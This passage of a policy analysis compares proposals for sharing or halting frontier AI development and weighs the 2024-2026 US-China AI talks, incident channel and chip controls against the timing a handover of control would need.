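The appendix gives no dates for these stages and no test for moving from one to the next, so each would begin when governments agreed to begin it. Scher and colleagues call the path hypothetical and do not recommend it. But a government that had sent its yearly reports and was waiting for talks on binding limits would have no agreed way to tell whether the other side was late.

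Before the treaty takes effect, a government could withdraw without any formal penalty. Afterwards, it would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. START I had much milder exit terms, since a party could leave on six months' notice and keep its remaining missiles.

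A superpower that had decided to leave would probably refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest some stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as kill switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters.

The treaty would share control only to a limited extent. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and amendments would need the consent of every member, so either country could prevent the other from resuming frontier training. Neither would gain access to the other's models without the owner's permission. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks, although American companies could apparently keep running their existing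 models.

A halt would also keep copied weights from going out of date, but the draft treaty does not require anyone to share them.

### Forethought's interim arrangement

Forethought offers its "Intelsat for AGI" as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Like the original Intelsat agreements, its draft treaty is an interim arrangement that starts with an American majority. The members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

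Intelsat's members renegotiated after control had served its main purpose for the United States, but under Forethought's draft, the AI project's partners could be renegotiating when control was most valuable. If the leader's gain from reneging doubled every six months, as in the seven-step illustration, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. A real gain would presumably level off well before that, but partners would still be relying on the leader's goodwill when it had the most to gain from reneging.

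The draft also does not specify what the definitive arrangements must contain, so they could leave the American share at 52%. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, and a leader that wanted to delay the talks could dispute its finding.

The partners' main protection is that major decisions require both two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The nine founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any four of them could block a major decision, such as the choice of company to build the system.

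The plain-English treaty at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds majority of votes. Because companies may buy equity but receive no votes, this could let the United States pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the treaty. If companies bought the whole 23% open to later investors, and their equity did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 68%. To prevent this, partners would need the founders' rule in the treaty itself.

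The draft has no rules for withdrawal. A partner that left and trained a large model without permission would be shut out of AI-related trade. If the United States seized the project, the other founders would rely on their kill switches and their parts of the encrypted weights.

Partners would gain all their formal powers when they signed. The only later stages scheduled are equity sales, which would pay for successive training runs, and the eventual renegotiation.

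### A project without the leader

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, leaves out the leader. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent, data and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool their resources in a few shared facilities.

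A group of countries without the United States would start far behind. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the other G7 countries had about one fourteenth of the American capacity. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost over $20 billion. The European Union has already committed more than €20 billion, which would pay for roughly one such cluster. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group with less money could still compete through better methods and a narrower focus. It would also need American chips, at least at first, and the United States could withhold them.

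The plan has no dated stages. Members would decide when to invest more, and could contribute different amounts of money, chips, data or people. If the project fell short of the frontier or some members left, the remaining members would still have data centres, trained staff and useful datasets. Stopping midway would therefore do less harm than it would in a handover that required partners to close their own projects.

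A joint project by the partners would not transfer any control from the leader, but it could make a later handover easier to enforce. In the two-period example, partners got 2 from racing and the leader got 9 from reneging. A strong joint project would raise the partners' payoff from racing and probably lower the leader's payoff from reneging, because the leader would face a serious competitor even after it broke its promise. Forethought likewise suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, and lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats they could make. But the leader might respond to a new competitor by racing harder.

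| | Halt treaty | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge-power project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the next stage | Agreement between governments, with no dates or tests | Talks due within five years of AGI, or in 2045 at the latest | Members' decisions to invest more |
| What happens if a party stops | No formal penalty before the treaty takes effect; loss of its chips afterwards | No withdrawal rules; kill switches and divided weights against an American takeover | The others continue with what they have built |
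| Whether control passes from the leader | China can block new frontier training but gets no American models | Partners can block major decisions, while the United States decides the rest | No |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues build on that statement in the first stage of their path.

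The next formal dialogue seems to have come only in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue it, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

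The governments left most of the channel's details open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

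Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle these points in the November round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, sets out a possible agenda. The two sides would first decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on what to report, how quickly, what information to share, and how to respond if one side fails to report. The commentary argues that the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. It also reports a suggestion by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could build trust with China first if Washington moved slowly.

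Describing the American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article.

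Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the pledge from the same interview. Under one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and under the other, a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

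There seems to be no public report that the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Restrictions in the same months

In mid-November, as Trump was leaving for Asia, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. China cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips, but its companies have rented them in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that foreign data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

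The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule together, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had done more than any other official to promote the incident channel. He saw no contradiction between that work and the restriction, saying in the interview after Shenzhen that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

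China also put export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News, and the White House was still negotiating over supplies in September 2026. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows it to buy. Bessent thought this was because China was trying to develop its own chips.

The new rule also affects countries other than China. Washington has now tightened the terms on which Singapore and Brazil, both possible partners in a handover, can buy chips. Tang reported that the rule took effect immediately. Partners that depended on the leader's chips or remote services would face the same risk of tighter terms at every stage.

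### How the steps compare with Osgood's rules

Osgood's plan relies on unilateral steps that invite a reply. The two governments negotiated the main steps of 2024 and 2026, so the sequence was not strictly GRIT. His criteria are still useful for judging how much the steps could have changed either side's beliefs.

| Step | Cost to a dishonest state | What the other side can check | Size compared with earlier steps |
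|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Almost none | Very little | Starting point |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Officials' time | Whether meetings take place | Similar to the Geneva talks |
| Incident channel, 2026 | None if it reports nothing | Whether messages arrive, but not whether any are missing | Larger if they use it |
| Human involvement in military AI, 2026 | Almost none | Very little | Wider subject, vaguer terms |

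A costly signal should be harder on a dishonest state than on an honest one, but the military pledge could have the opposite effect. A state that kept it might lose some speed in battle because its officers had to approve decisions a machine could have made faster. A state that secretly broke it would lose nothing, since the other side has no agreed way to inspect its command systems.

The incident channel has more potential. A government that reported a dangerous failure in one of its models would embarrass itself and reveal something about its capabilities, so a few honest reports would be better evidence of good faith than another declaration. They would also be the sort of small, repeated step that Osgood recommended, because each government could report an incident without waiting for a new agreement.

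Osgood's later rules require the initiator to carry out an announced step on schedule. The two governments announced in September that the dialogue would meet by November, and Bessent repeated the plan in public. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm in itself, but the timetable is one of the few parts of these agreements that outsiders can check.

The chip rule is the clearest conflict with Osgood's advice, because he warned that threats destroy the credibility of conciliatory acts. The rule's defenders could reply, with some force, that he also told initiators to protect their security, that GRIT never required a state to arm its rival, and that the rule closes a loophole in existing controls. But the United States issued the rule only days before the summit, and the day after it Bessent was still stressing the need to keep the American lead. China could reasonably infer that Washington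 was willing to discuss accidents but not to share any of its advantage.

The two countries have completed parts of the first two stages of the path that Scher and colleagues describe. They have made statements on prohibited uses and agreed to open a channel, but they have not promised to refrain from AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure or to give notice of large training runs. Of the nine steps in a handover, they have agreed to the mildest, incident notices. They have also discussed sharing test methods, which reveals less than sharing test results.

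Small steps can still be worth taking if they prevent a misunderstanding. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries last longer, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Those contacts would help in negotiating something larger, although neither government has proposed negotiating a handover.

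### How long the lead might last

The time available for a handover depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Abecassis and colleagues reported that some open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about three months behind the best closed models in certain abilities, but that open models in general lagged by more than six months.

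These estimates are about a year old, and comparisons of released models leave out any that a laboratory keeps for its own use. The gap in chips may be much wider. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending the restrictions at the time.

If the lead is about six months, the historical schedules were much longer. START I took seven years to reach its final limits, 14 times the lead. Intelsat took 15 years to move from an American majority to full management by the organisation itself, and the Panama Canal transfer took 22. Even the seven-step illustration, at 28 months, is almost five times as long as the estimated lead.

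Some provisions of the published plans look slow on this scale. The halt treaty's 12-month notice period is twice as long as the lead, although the halt would remain in force during that time. The treaty gives an accused party five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Its authors think that even five days may be too long, and expect that reviewing the treaty every three years may not be often enough.

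### How fast AI is improving

Fast progress would also limit the time for a handover. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think this automation could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A handover that began in December 2026 and took as long as START I's reductions would end in December 2033, at the far end of the forecast range.

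Spending gives a rough idea of the pace so far. Abecassis and colleagues base their projections on past growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the cost of the largest training runs, which means the cost doubles roughly every nine and a half months. If that trend continued, which is not certain, the cost would grow about 14-fold over the three years that START I allowed for its first phase. Models' capabilities do not increase in proportion to spending, however.

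Reneging could start to benefit the leader sooner if progress is fast. The seven-step illustration assumed that the gain from reneging doubled every six months. The table shows what happens at other doubling times if the steps do not reduce the gain.

| Time for the gain from reneging to double | When reneging starts to pay | Longest step that lets seven steps finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Just before month 28 | Just under 4 months |
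| 6 months | Just before month 14 | Just under 2 months |
| 3 months | Month 7 | About 1 month |

Forecasts and spending figures do not show how quickly a real leader's gain from reneging would grow. But if AI began to automate its own research, the row with the slowest growth would be hard to rely on.

### When a short lead makes sharing cheaper

The same evidence also supports the opposite reading. If rivals can match today's frontier models within months, sole control of those models is worth less, so the leader gives up less by sharing it. A leader that expected to lose its advantage would have good reason to trade a share of control while partners would still offer something in return. In 1946, expecting a long atomic monopoly made American officials less willing to make such a trade.

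Better methods could also make it easier to spread the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues note that improvements in algorithms and data rapidly increase what a model trained with a given amount of computing can do. But the cost of training frontier models is growing, so partners could find it easy to match an old model and still be unable to build the next one.

When its lead is short, the leader gives up less by sharing and is more willing to do it. But a small concession is less convincing, and partners that expect to catch up soon will offer less in return, so both sides get less from the exchange.

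The two readings differ mainly over how the gap between leader and followers changes. The gap in capability can grow even if the gap in time stays the same. Suppose followers stay six months behind while the leader's progress becomes twice as fast. They still reach the leader's present level in six months, but by then the leader is twice as far ahead in capability as it would have been at the old pace. The leader then loses little by sharing its old models, but has more reason to keep its newest ones.

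The gap might not stay at six months either. It would shrink if the leader's advances came from methods that others could copy or rediscover, and grow if those advances depended on large numbers of chips, which the American controls keep from China, or on AI systems that do research inside the leader's laboratories. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies to stop releasing the weights of powerful models, which would also widen the gap. The estimates from 2025 do not show which effect is stronger.

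### Steps at the speed of diplomacy

Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the dialogue of September 2026, the same time as the entire handover takes in the seven-step illustration. The two governments then planned to hold the next round within about two months. If each step of a handover needed one such round, and every round happened on schedule, seven steps would take 14 months. That is about when reneging becomes worthwhile if the gain from it doubles every six months.

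Elections also limit the schedule, because a new American president will take office in January 2029. Seven steps of four months each, starting in December 2026, would end in April 2029, so the new president would have to carry out the last step of a promise someone else had made. Finishing before the change of president would leave about three and a half months for each step, including the time for partners to check it.

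Governments could save time by negotiating the whole schedule at the start, as the United States and Panama did, instead of before each step. The initial negotiation would take longer, but officials could then carry out each transfer as soon as inspectors confirmed the one before it. If the schedule specified a number of chips or a particular model, however, rapid progress could make a promised transfer nearly worthless by the time it was due. Promising partners a fixed share of the leader's computing power, or each new model within a set number of weeks, would protect them better.
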